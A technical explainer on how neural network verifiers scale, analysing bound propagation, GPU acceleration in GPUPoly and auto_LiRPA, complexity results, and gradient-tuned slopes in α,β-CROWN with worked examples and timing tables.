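# GPU-accelerated bound propagation and the scaling of neural network verification

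## What a neural network verifier computes and what its scaling curve shows

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a trained network for every input in some region. Testing cannot do this, because the region usually holds infinitely many inputs and an untested one may produce a bad output. Engineers want such proofs for systems where a single bad output could cause serious harm, such as aircraft and robot controllers.

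The size of the networks that verifiers can handle has grown quickly. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reported in *Reluplex* that earlier dedicated tools were limited to one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, while their own solver handled networks of 300 neurons. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) report in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that verifiers now handle networks with millions of parameters. Neurons and parameters are different units, but the increase is large in either. Over the same years the leading verifiers, especially α,β-CROWN, moved their arithmetic onto graphics processors (GPUs). It is harder to say how much of the increase came from the hardware, and the question first needs some definitions.

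### The verification problem

A ReLU network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every entry. The output layer omits the ReLU. A layer's width is its number of neurons, and the network's depth is its number of layers. Because ReLU is linear on each side of zero, the network is piecewise linear, meaning the input space divides into many regions and the output is a linear function of the input within each one.

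The verification problem is to decide whether a given property of the output holds for every input in a given region. The usual example is robustness. Suppose a network classifies 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and correctly labels an image x₀ as a 7. The region is the set of images whose every pixel lies within ε of the corresponding pixel of x₀, where ε is the perturbation radius. The network gives each digit a score and picks the digit with the highest. The property holds if the margin, which is the score for 7 minus the score for any other digit, stays above zero throughout the region. With 784 pixels, the region is a box with 2^784 corners, which is too many to check, and checking them all would not be enough because the smallest margin can lie in the interior.

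*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) puts all such problems into one form by appending layers to the network so that it outputs a single number, which is positive exactly when the property holds. Verification then means finding out whether the minimum of that number over the region is positive.

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. An incomplete verifier may fail to prove a true property. In practice a complete one may too, because users set a time limit and the verifier reports "unknown" when it runs out. Even if the algorithm is sound, a bug in the code can make the verifier report false properties as proven. Troxell and colleagues found such a bug in a popular verifier by building problems whose answers they knew in advance. Its developers have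 since fixed the bug.

### Unstable neurons, the triangle and the split

Bunel and colleagues use a toy network that shows where the difficulty comes from. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden neurons:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), y = −a − b.

The task is to prove that y > −5. The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Both ReLU inputs lie between −4 and 4, so a and b are each between 0 and 4, and y is at least −8. That bound is valid but too loose to prove y > −5, because it allows a and b to both equal 4, although one of them is always zero.

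Both neurons are unstable because their inputs can be positive or negative within the region. A neuron whose input is never negative copies it, and one whose input is never positive outputs zero. These stable neurons are linear, so the verifier handles them without losing precision. It has to approximate or split an unstable neuron.

The standard approximation is the triangle relaxation, which Ehlers introduced in 2017. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. On a graph, the ReLU is a bent line from (l, 0) through the origin to (u, u). The relaxation lets the output v be any point in the triangle that this bent line spans:

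v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the toy network, with l = −4 and u = 4, the last inequality gives a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 4)/2 and b ≤ (−x₁ − x₂ + 4)/2. Adding them gives a + b ≤ 4, so y ≥ −4, which proves the property. Replacing every unstable ReLU in a network with its triangle produces a linear program, the LP relaxation, whose minimum is a sound lower bound on the true minimum. Bound propagation takes even less computation. It keeps one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound for each ReLU and passes them backward through the layers until they depend only on the input.

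The triangle does not always suffice. Troxell and colleagues use pairs of neurons that share an input s but have different biases. A small case has output

y = 0.25 + ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s), with s between −2 and 2.

ReLU(s + 1) is never smaller than ReLU(s), so y is at least 0.25. But the relaxation treats the two neurons separately, so at s = −1 it allows ReLU(s + 1) to be 0 while ReLU(s) is 0.5. The resulting lower bound is −0.25, which is too low to prove that y is positive.

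The verifier can now split the second neuron into two cases. If s ≤ 0, the neuron outputs zero and y is at least 0.25. If s ≥ 0, both neurons copy their inputs and y equals 1.25. Both cases have positive bounds, so the property holds. In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier bounds a problem and, if the bound is inconclusive, splits it into subproblems and bounds each one. It usually splits by fixing one unstable ReLU as active or inactive. It discards a subproblem once its lower bound is positive, and it stops when none remain or when it finds an input that violates the property. Tighter bounds mean fewer subproblems, but they usually take more computation.

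### How hard the problem is

With k unstable neurons there are at most 2^k combinations of active and inactive, and each combination leaves an ordinary linear program. Katz and colleagues argued that no method is likely to escape this kind of growth in general, because deciding whether the region contains an input that violates the property is NP-complete. A proposed violation can be checked quickly by running it through the network, but finding one can be as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a set of logical clauses with three terms each. Their proof turns clauses into neurons using the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which equals 1 if any of the three 0-or-1 inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

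Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in that proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. They also showed that it becomes solvable in polynomial time once the number of ReLU neurons is bounded, so the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. Proving that a property holds for every input is the complementary problem, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) showed that it is coNP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. Approximate verification is also hard in the worst case. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) cites a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true robust radius.

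A network with ℓ layers, d inputs and at most n neurons in each hidden layer can have on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions, and one can verify it by checking every region. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method is essentially the best possible in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture about 3-SAT. The networks that Katz and colleagues studied, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu, have 5 inputs and 6 hidden layers, so the exponent is 30. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the worst-case number of regions by 2^30, about a billion.

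These are worst-case results, and networks trained for practical tasks are often far from the worst case. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so a naive search could face 2^300 combinations. Reluplex made 1,522,384 splits to prove one property on 41 of these networks, or about 37,000 per network. The longest chain of nested splits in each network averaged 47, and a full tree of that depth would have about 10^14 leaves. Katz and colleagues often saw that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds fixed all the others.

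More recent figures are consistent with this. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gave α,β-CROWN 45 seconds of branch and bound per robustness query. The share of queries that timed out was 1% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 1.6% on GTSRB (traffic signs), 1% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 5% on TaxiNet, an aircraft-taxiing task that ran without a GPU. The unsolved share is much higher on problems that a benchmark's designers pick for difficulty. On a set of fully connected MNIST networks, Troxell and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN settled 41 of 90 problems within 360 seconds, on a server with 32 CPU cores. NP-completeness is therefore a poor guide to how long a particular problem will take. If P ≠ NP, no verifier can run in polynomial time on every problem, even on faster hardware.

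### Running time as three factors

A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different numbers at once, so it works well on calculations made up of many identical, independent pieces. Matrix multiplication is the standard example, since no entry of the product depends on any other. A GPU works poorly on long chains of steps that each need the result of the last, such as the simplex method, the classic way to solve linear programs and the core of Reluplex, which can need millions of steps for a large network. Bound propagation is mostly matrix multiplication, and separate subproblems need the same multiplications on different numbers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPU can process tens of thousands of subproblems simultaneously.

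A simple cost model keeps the effects apart:

running time = number of subproblems × work per subproblem ÷ arithmetic rate.

Work is the number of arithmetic operations, regardless of hardware. The rate is how fast the verifier actually performs them, which can be well below the chip's advertised peak if there is too little to do in parallel. A GPU directly raises only the rate. The number of subproblems depends on the network, the region, the tightness of the bounds and the choice of splits. The work depends on the bounding method and the size of the network. Moving to a GPU may lead a developer to change the bounding method too. All three factors then change at once, so a bare comparison of "CPU verifier" and "GPU verifier" is hard to interpret.

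If the rate rises 1,000-fold and the time limit stays the same, the verifier can perform 1,000 times as many operations. The factor by which the network can then grow, c in the table, depends on how fast the number of operations increases with network size.

| How running time grows | Condition | What the speed-up buys |
|---|---|---|
| With width squared | c² = 1,000 | 32 times the width |
| With width cubed | c³ = 1,000 | 10 times the width |
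| With depth squared times width cubed, both growing together | c⁵ = 1,000 | 4 times the depth and width |
| Doubles with each further split | 2^k = 1,000 | 10 more splits (k = 10) |

The survey by Li, Xie and Li gives the computation as depth times width squared for interval arithmetic and depth times width cubed for linear bounds. Computing linear bounds on the neurons of every hidden layer adds a second factor of depth, because the verifier then starts a backward pass from each layer.

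The last row assumes a balanced tree, in which every branch needs the same number of splits. A verifier that bounds one subproblem per second can complete about 8 levels of such a tree within a 360-second limit. At 1,000 subproblems per second, it can complete about 18. The extra 10 levels can be enough to decide a problem that the slower verifier narrowly failed to finish, but they help little with a problem that needs 60 levels.

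Larger networks tend to increase both the work per subproblem and the number of subproblems, so a 1,000-fold speed-up has to cover both. If the work grows with the cube of the width, doubling the width uses a factor of 8 and leaves a factor of 125, enough for about 7 further splits. Suppose instead that the starting network needs 20 splits and that this number rises in proportion to the width. The width can then grow by a factor c, where c³ × 2^(20(c−1)) = 1,000, which gives c ≈ 1.4. The same hardware that allows a network 10 times wider when no search is needed allows one 40% wider here. Real search trees are lopsided, as the ACAS Xu figures show, so the compute needed should usually lie between these two cases.

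### The scaling curve

A scaling curve plots running time against network size. It is meaningful only if the rest of the problem is held fixed, especially the perturbation radius. Katz and colleagues checked one ACAS Xu network around one input at five radii. The proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 14,560 seconds at 0.1, so a 10-fold larger radius took over 2,000 times as long. Even the fraction of unstable neurons is an imperfect guide to difficulty. Troxell and colleagues found that it had little effect on the rate of timeouts when the output was sensitive to only a few input coordinates.

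When runtime is plotted against network size with logarithmic scales on both axes, cubic growth is a straight line of slope 3, and exponential growth bends upward. Hardware that is faster by a constant factor moves the whole curve down by the same distance. This increases the size of the largest network that can be verified within the time limit, by a lot if the curve is shallow and by very little if it is steep. A lower growth rate makes the curve flatter, so the advantage over the old method widens as networks get larger. The two questions about results since 2020 are which networks became verifiable once the arithmetic moved to GPUs, and whether the curve only moved down or also changed slope.

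## Bound propagation as matrix multiplication on a GPU

Bound propagation accounts for most of the arithmetic that moved to GPUs. Zhang and colleagues (CROWN, 2018) and Singh and colleagues (DeepPoly, 2019) published nearly the same version of it within a few months of each other. Both methods work backward from the network's output to its input, and the most compute-intensive part of each step is a matrix multiplication.

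### The backward pass

For one hidden layer, let y = Wv + b be the input vector to the ReLUs, where v is the previous layer's output, and let z = ReLU(y) be their output. Suppose the verifier needs an upper bound on a scalar output F = c·z, where z comes from the last hidden layer and c holds the output weights.

It first needs straight-line bounds for every ReLU. If the input of an unstable neuron lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

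αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation. The lower line stands in for the triangle's two lower edges, and its slope is a free choice, which α,β-CROWN tunes by gradient steps. For a stable neuron both lines coincide with the ReLU, so the replacement is exact.

The pass then has five steps:

1. Start with the row of coefficients c on the outputs z of the last hidden layer.
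2. Replace each ReLU with one of its two lines. If its coefficient is positive, a larger ReLU output would raise F, so the upper line gives a safe bound. If the coefficient is negative, a smaller ReLU output would raise F, so the lower line does. Multiply the coefficient by the slope of the chosen line, and add the coefficient times the line's intercept to a running constant.
3. Substitute y = Wv + b. This multiplies the row of coefficients by the matrix W and adds the row times b to the constant. The coefficients now apply to the layer before.
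4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the coefficients apply to the network's input x. The result is F ≤ a·x + d for every x in the region.
5. Take the worst input. Where an entry of a is positive, set that input to its highest value, and where it is negative, to its lowest. If the region is a box of radius ε around x₀, the bound is a·x₀ + ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …) + d.

No replacement lowers the value for any input, so the final bound is sound. A lower bound uses the same steps with the two lines swapped in step 2.

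Interval propagation applies interval arithmetic layer by layer in the opposite direction, from input to output. The limits for the next layer are

lowest y = W⁺l + W⁻u + b, highest y = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where l and u are now the lowest and highest values of the layer before, W⁺ keeps only the positive weights, and W⁻ keeps only the negative ones. This costs only a few times as much as running the network once. As with Bunel and colleagues' toy network, it treats neurons that share inputs as if they were independent. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, illustrate this with two inputs between −1 and 1 and the neurons y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. The sum y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. Interval propagation gives −4 to 4.

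### A worked example

Adding a ReLU to each neuron gives an example in which the interval bound, the linear bound and the true maximum all differ:

z = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂).

Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so interval propagation puts each ReLU output between 0 and 2, and z is at most 4.

For the linear bound, l = −2 and u = 2 give the upper line ReLU(y) ≤ y/2 + 1. Both coefficients in z are positive, so both ReLUs take that line:

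z ≤ y₁/2 + 1 + y₂/2 + 1 = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2.

The x₂ terms cancel, and the worst input is x₁ = 1, so z is at most 3.

The true maximum is 2. If both neurons are active, z = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is active, z equals y₁ or y₂, and neither exceeds 2. The remaining error comes from the triangle relaxation. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, each ReLU outputs 1, but the upper line allows 1.5. The full LP relaxation also gives 3, so only a tighter relaxation or a split can improve the bound.

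Changing a sign shows that a badly chosen slope can make linear bounds looser than interval bounds. Let p = ReLU(y₁) − ReLU(y₂), whose true maximum is also 2. The second coefficient is negative, so an upper bound on p needs the lower line αy₂ for the second ReLU. With α = 0 the bound is (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, which is at most 2 and therefore exact. With α = 1 it is −x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 + 1, which can reach 3, while interval propagation gives 2.

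*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepPoly's safeguard against this. At every layer on the way back, DeepPoly also computes a bound from the intervals it already has for that layer, and it keeps the smallest of these bounds. In the example, the intervals for the two ReLU outputs already give p ≤ 2, so the bad slope does no harm.

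### Why every layer needs its own pass

The upper line for a ReLU depends on l and u, the bounds on that neuron's input. Interval propagation gives exact bounds for the first hidden layer when the region is a box, but its bounds become loose in deeper layers. CROWN and DeepPoly therefore run the same backward pass from every hidden neuron, one layer after another. The pass for layer 5 uses the lines of layers 1 to 4, so the verifier must finish those layers first.

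Looser values of l and u raise the upper line. At y = 0, where the ReLU outputs zero, the line has height −ul/(u − l), which is 1 for bounds of ±2 and 2 for bounds of ±4. The extra height loosens the bounds on the next layer, which raises that layer's upper lines in turn.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread networks over two GPUs and used intervals for some of the hidden layers to limit data transfer between the GPUs. On a network of four layers with 256 neurons each, the output bounds differed from those of CROWN on a single GPU by up to 2.5. On a six-layer network from a verification competition, they differed by up to 792. The bounds were still sound, but a bound that loose is useless for proving that one class score exceeds another.

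Müller and colleagues also tested CROWN-IBP, a faster GPU method that uses intervals for the hidden layers and a linear backward pass only from the output. On a normally trained MNIST network with six layers of 500 neurons (6×500), CROWN-IBP took a median of 130 microseconds per image and verified none of the 9,844 images that the network classified correctly. GPUPoly, their GPU version of DeepPoly, took 9.06 milliseconds per image and verified 7,291. The gap was smaller on networks trained to be easy to verify, and in one case the two methods verified almost the same number of images (9,332 and 9,338).

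Most of the computation goes into bounding the hidden layers. A backward pass from one output number carries a single row of coefficients, and multiplying that row by an N × N weight matrix W takes N² multiplications. Li and colleagues compare the computation in this pass to that of an ordinary gradient. But all N neurons in a hidden layer need bounds, so the verifier stacks N rows into a coefficient matrix. Multiplying that matrix by W takes N³ multiplications, because each of the N² entries in the result is a sum of N products. The ReLU step only rescales columns, which takes N² multiplications.

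Bounding layer ℓ takes about ℓ such products to get back to the input. Over n layers that is roughly n²/2 products, so the total work is O(n²N³), as Müller and colleagues report for DeepPoly. The 6×500 network needs 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 products if we treat the input as 500 numbers. At 125 million multiplications each, that is about 1.9 billion for the upper bounds and the same for the lower bounds, compared with about 1.5 million to run the network on one image.

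### What runs in parallel

Nearly all of these calculations are independent. Within a layer, no neuron's row depends on another's, so a GPU can process all the rows at once. It can also compute all the columns of a matrix product at once. Each entry is a sum of N products, which GPUPoly adds in sequence.

The layers must be processed in sequence. Each product in a backward pass starts from the result of the previous one, and the pass for a deeper layer cannot begin until the earlier layers have their bounds. The verifier cannot avoid this by multiplying the weight matrices together beforehand, because the line it chooses at each ReLU depends on the signs of the coefficients there. Adding processors speeds up each of the 15 products in the 6×500 network, but the products must still run one after another.

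The exponent in N³ depends on the multiplication algorithm, not the hardware. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* (2022) explains, the method also works on large matrices, because one can divide each matrix into four blocks, treat the blocks as entries, and repeat the division inside each block. Doubling the width then requires seven times as many multiplications instead of eight, which gives an exponent of about 2.81.

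At a width of 500 this would save a factor of about 3 at most, before counting the extra additions. Later algorithms have lower exponents, but the exponent cannot go below 2, because writing down the answer takes N² steps, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024). In November 2026 OpenAI claimed a proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25. This theoretical result still awaited independent review and would not make computers faster, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years*. GPUPoly uses the standard method, which takes N³ multiplications.

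### How GPUPoly handles larger networks

Moving DeepPoly to a GPU is fairly direct for fully connected layers, since their coefficient matrices are dense and GPUs multiply dense matrices well. Convolutional layers, which most image networks use, are harder. Each neuron depends on only a small window of the previous layer, through a filter that all positions share, so most entries of the equivalent weight matrix are zero. A plain matrix multiplication would spend most of its time and memory on these zeros. The existing CPU version of DeepPoly avoided this by storing each nonzero coefficient with its index, but that scatters the numbers through memory, which suits neither a GPU nor a CPU's vector instructions.

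Müller and colleagues instead worked out in advance where the nonzero coefficients must lie. They call the neurons in an earlier layer that can influence a given neuron its dependence set. For a convolution this set is a block W positions wide, W positions high and as deep as the layer has channels. Its width follows a simple rule on the way back through the layers:

new W = (W − 1) × stride + filter width,

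starting from W = 1, where the stride is the distance that the filter moves between neighbouring neurons. In their illustration, a neuron sits above a 3 × 3 filter and then a 2 × 2 filter, both with stride 1, and every layer has two channels. Its dependence sets are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 of the 50 neurons one layer back and 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 of the 72 neurons two layers back. GPUPoly packs the coefficients for each set into a small dense matrix and multiplies that.

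The saving depends on the network's depth and strides. With 3 × 3 filters and stride 1, a set is 11 positions wide after five layers and covers about 12% of a 32 × 32 image. With stride 2, it is 31 positions wide after four layers and covers almost the whole image.

The convolutional routine runs in parallel over the rows of the coefficient matrix and the channels of the earlier layer, but steps through the filter and window positions one at a time. In residual networks, where the signal splits into two branches that later rejoin, GPUPoly carries the coefficients back through each branch separately and adds them where the branches split.

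GPUPoly also skips work that cannot improve the result, a technique Müller and colleagues call early termination. The linear bounds for a stable neuron are exact, so tighter limits on its input gain nothing. GPUPoly first runs a quick interval pass, which shows many neurons to be stable, and starts a backward pass only for the others. During the backward pass, it regularly recomputes the limits and drops the rows of neurons that have become stable. To remove rows in parallel, it assigns a thread to each row, which marks the row 1 to keep or 0 to drop. A running total of the marks gives each remaining row its new position. Early termination leaves the final bounds unchanged and, in the worst case, when no neuron is stable, saves nothing.

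### The speed-ups

Müller and colleagues timed GPUPoly against the multi-core CPU version of DeepPoly on the first 500 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. The two programs are equally precise, so the comparison is only of speed. The speed-ups below are ratios of the median times per image. DiffAI is a training method that makes a network easier to verify by including bounds on its worst-case behaviour in the training objective.

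| Network | Neurons | Training | DeepPoly, CPU | GPUPoly, GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×500 | 3,010 | Ordinary | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms | 916 |
| CIFAR-10 6×500 | 3,010 | Ordinary | 15 s | 8.04 ms | 1,866 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 48,000 | DiffAI | 12 s | 0.537 ms | 22,346 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,000 | DiffAI | 38 s | 0.730 ms | 52,055 |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 88,000 | Ordinary | 271 s | 266 ms | 1,019 |
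| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 230,000 | DiffAI | 309 s | 4.54 ms | 68,062 |

The paper's text reports a speed-up of "up to 250x" on ordinarily trained networks, but its median times imply 916 to 1,866. The text also says CROWN-IBP is over 2,000 times faster than GPUPoly on these networks, while the medians imply at most 887. Both statements would fit an earlier, slower version of GPUPoly, so the text may predate the final measurements. For DiffAI networks, the text and the medians agree, at about 68,000.

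The speed-ups do not follow network size. ConvSuper has more neurons than either version of ConvBig, but its speed-up is 20 to 50 times smaller. Among the ordinarily trained networks, the speed-up stays in the same range from 3,010 to 88,000 neurons. From MNIST 6×500 to ConvSuper, the running time rose 33-fold on the CPU and 29-fold on the GPU, which is close to what a constant speed-up would produce. However, these two networks have different kinds of layer, so the comparison is not conclusive. Among the three DiffAI networks, the speed-up rises with size, but two of them use a different dataset from the third, and from CIFAR-10 ConvBig to ConvLarge it rises by only 30% while the number of neurons nearly quadruples.

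How the networks were trained explains the pattern much better. DiffAI training leaves few neurons unstable, so early termination removes most of the rows on the GPU, whereas the CPU program always completes every pass. On MNIST, ConvSuper took 23 times as long as ConvBig on the CPU but 495 times as long on the GPU, and most of that difference is probably due to early termination on ConvBig.

Müller and colleagues also ran GPUPoly on pairs of residual networks with the same architecture, one trained with DiffAI and the other with PGD training, which shows the network deliberately altered images but does not use bounds. On ResNet18, with 558,000 neurons, the median time was 397 seconds after PGD training and 16.9 milliseconds after DiffAI, a ratio of about 23,000. On ResNetTiny, with 311,000 neurons, the ratio was about 2,900. The hardware and program were the same within each pair, and the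 perturbation radius was about 16 times larger for the DiffAI networks, which should have made them harder to verify. The training method therefore changed the running time by more than moving from CPU to GPU did on any ordinarily trained network.

This matters for the paper's best-known result, the verification of a 34-layer network with 967,000 neurons in 34.5 milliseconds. The network was trained with DiffAI and classified only 356 of the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. GPUPoly verified 229 of those. A PGD-trained ResNet18 classified 823 correctly but took 397 seconds per image to verify. The 34.5 milliseconds is also a median. Runtimes for networks trained to be verifiable have a long tail and can be orders of magnitude longer when early termination fails.

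The PGD results are the better guide to how GPUPoly's running time grows. From ResNetTiny to ResNet18, the number of neurons rose 1.8-fold and the running time 34-fold. The formula n²N³, applied to each network's depth n and average layer width N, predicts only about a fourfold rise. The formula assumes fully connected layers, and a difference in the share of unstable neurons could account for part of the gap, so the formula gives a rough estimate at best for networks of this type.

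The GPU itself probably accounts for only a small part of the remaining speed-up, a factor of roughly 900 to 1,900 on ordinarily trained networks. The GPU, an Nvidia V100, is specified to perform about 7 trillion double-precision operations per second, and the 14-core Xeon processor that ran DeepPoly about 0.6 trillion. That is a ratio of about 12, and the ratio of their memory speeds is similar. If both programs had used their chips equally well on the same operations, the speed-up would have been around 12. The remaining factor of about 75 to 155 must come from the software, which uses dense blocks in place of indexed coefficients, makes better use of the hardware's parallelism, and terminates early in some cases, since ordinarily trained networks have stable neurons too. Müller and colleagues report no run with early termination switched off and no CPU version of their dense algorithm,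 so the effects of these three changes can't be separated using their data.

The comparison slightly understates GPUPoly's speed-ups because DeepPoly ran on a faster CPU. DeepPoly's machine had 14 cores at 2.6 GHz, while GPUPoly's host computer had 10 cores at 2.2 GHz. On the slower CPU, DeepPoly would have taken up to 1.7 times as long, and the speed-ups would have been larger by the same factor.

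The GPU did arithmetic faster, while early termination and the dependence sets reduced the amount of arithmetic needed. A CPU program could also use these two methods. Early termination can also change how running time grows, because the time then depends on the number of unstable neurons in a layer instead of the total number, and the two need not grow at the same rate.

### The same step in auto_LiRPA

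auto_LiRPA, the library underneath α,β-CROWN, performs the same backward pass for almost any function. It builds on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and represents the function as a computation graph, in which each node is an elementary operation such as a matrix multiplication, an addition or a ReLU. Every type of node has its own rule for linear bounds. For a product xy with both factors between 0 and 1, for example, xy ≥ x + y − 1 and xy ≤ x are valid bounds. Li and colleagues list rules for sine, tanh, division and many other operations, so the method also covers control problems in which a network is only one part of a larger formula.

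The pass gives the output node a coefficient of 1 and every other node 0. To process a node, it splits the node's coefficients by sign, multiplies them by the matching linear bounds, and adds the results to the coefficients of the nodes that feed it. It processes a node only after all the nodes that use its value have contributed to its coefficients, so residual connections need no special treatment. Li and colleagues use the example of a system whose next state is x + 0.1 × NN(x), where NN is a neural network. Suppose that NN(x) equals −5x and x lies between −1 and 1. The addition contributes 1 to the coefficient of x and the network contributes −0.5, for a total of 0.5, so the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval propagation would bound the two terms separately and give −1.5 to 1.5.

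The library can compute the limits l and u of each hidden neuron by running the same pass again with that neuron as the output. Li and colleagues call this the simplest and tightest of several options, and for fully connected networks it has the same n²N³ complexity as DeepPoly. The library uses PyTorch's GPU routines for the multiplication, whereas Müller and colleagues wrote their own. They did this partly because the CROWN implementations then available in frameworks like PyTorch ran out of memory at around 170,000 neurons, and partly because standard routines do not control rounding errors.

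The main advantage of building on PyTorch is flexibility. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the library can bound up to hundreds of thousands of subproblems in one pass by giving the coefficient matrix an extra dimension with one slice per subproblem. PyTorch can also differentiate the bound with respect to every slope α, and α,β-CROWN uses these gradients to tighten the bound.

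## Replacing the linear-programming solver with gradient ascent

Before 2020, complete verifiers usually bounded a subproblem by solving its LP relaxation with a general-purpose solver, most often the commercial program Gurobi. α,β-CROWN replaces that solver with gradient ascent on the free parameters of a bound-propagation pass.

### One linear program per subproblem

*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) describes the use of LP solvers as a choice of tightness over scalability. The LP relaxation gave much tighter bounds than bound propagation with slopes set by a simple rule. It also handled splits directly. The verifier fixes a ReLU with input z as active by adding the constraint z ≥ 0, or as inactive by adding z ≤ 0. If the splits on a branch contradict each other, the linear program has no solution.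 The solver detects this, and the verifier discards the subproblem.

The linear-programming (LP) solver was slow. In branch and bound, a child subproblem differs from its parent by a single constraint, so the simplex method can restart from the parent's solution. But its steps must run one after another, so a GPU speeds it up little. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that BaBSR, the LP-based verifier of Bunel and colleagues, could use only one CPU core effectively because of its LP solver, Gurobi. Standard solvers also tend to treat a convolution as a general matrix, so they don't exploit its structure.

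On a small CIFAR-10 network with 3,172 ReLUs, BaBSR averaged 1,021 subproblems in 2,368 seconds, or 2.3 seconds each. At that rate, an hour is enough to search a balanced tree about 9 levels deep.

### Tuning the slopes

Xu and colleagues replaced the linear program with bound propagation, which is far faster but normally too loose. To tighten the bound, they optimised the slope α of each unstable ReLU's lower line. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice only makes it looser. The verifier computes the bound, differentiates it with respect to every α, moves each α a small step in the direction that tightens the bound, and resets any α outside the range to the nearest endpoint. Later papers call this method α-CROWN.

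The earlier example p = ReLU(y₁) − ReLU(y₂), with y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂ and both inputs between −1 and 1, shows the steps. With slope α on the second ReLU, the upper bound is

p ≤ (½ − α)x₁ + (½ + α)x₂ + 1,

and its maximum over the box is |½ − α| + |½ + α| + 1. For α above ½ this equals 2α + 1, so its derivative is 2. Starting from α = 1 with a step size of 0.1, the slope goes to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the bound falls from 3 to 2.6, 2.2 and 2. The true maximum is 2, and the derivative there is zero, so the steps stop. For a lower bound the steps go upward, which is why the method is called gradient ascent.

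Xu and colleagues report that Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that, if the bounds l and u on the hidden neurons stay fixed, the best choice of α gives exactly the optimum of the LP relaxation. This follows from LP duality. The dual of a linear program attaches a nonnegative multiplier to each inequality. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, and the best choice gives the exact optimum.

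*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2021) shows how the multipliers determine α. Let μ be the multiplier on the triangle's edge v ≥ 0 and γ the multiplier on its edge v ≥ z. Adding the two weighted inequalities gives (μ + γ)v ≥ γz, or v ≥ αz with α = γ/(μ + γ). Choosing α therefore divides the weight between the triangle's two lower edges. If the gradient steps end early, the bound is somewhat looser than the LP optimum but still valid.

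### Why tuned slopes can beat the linear program

The LP relaxation needs fixed values of the intermediate bounds l and u before the solver starts, because making them variables would make the problem nonlinear. In bound propagation, the gradient can also run through the earlier backward passes that produce l and u. Those passes have slopes of their own, so the verifier can tighten l and u along with the final bound.

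Xu and colleagues plotted the bound over 200 steps of gradient ascent. It started well below the LP bound and overtook it within those steps. They then built a second LP from the tuned intermediate bounds, and its bound was slightly tighter than the one from gradient ascent. The advantage of gradient ascent over the first LP therefore came entirely from better intermediate bounds.

Wang and colleagues ran a broader test on seven networks, with 200 test images for each. On an MNIST network, the LP relaxation with ordinary CROWN intermediate bounds verified 3.5% of the images, taking 22 seconds per image. Bound propagation with tuned slopes, including those for the intermediate bounds, verified 14% in 2.7 seconds per image. On the six CIFAR-10 networks, the tuned bounds were much faster than the LP but hardly tighter. They verified the same share of images or up to one percentage point more,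 in 1.6 to 5.5 seconds per image compared with 119 to 1,570 for the LP.

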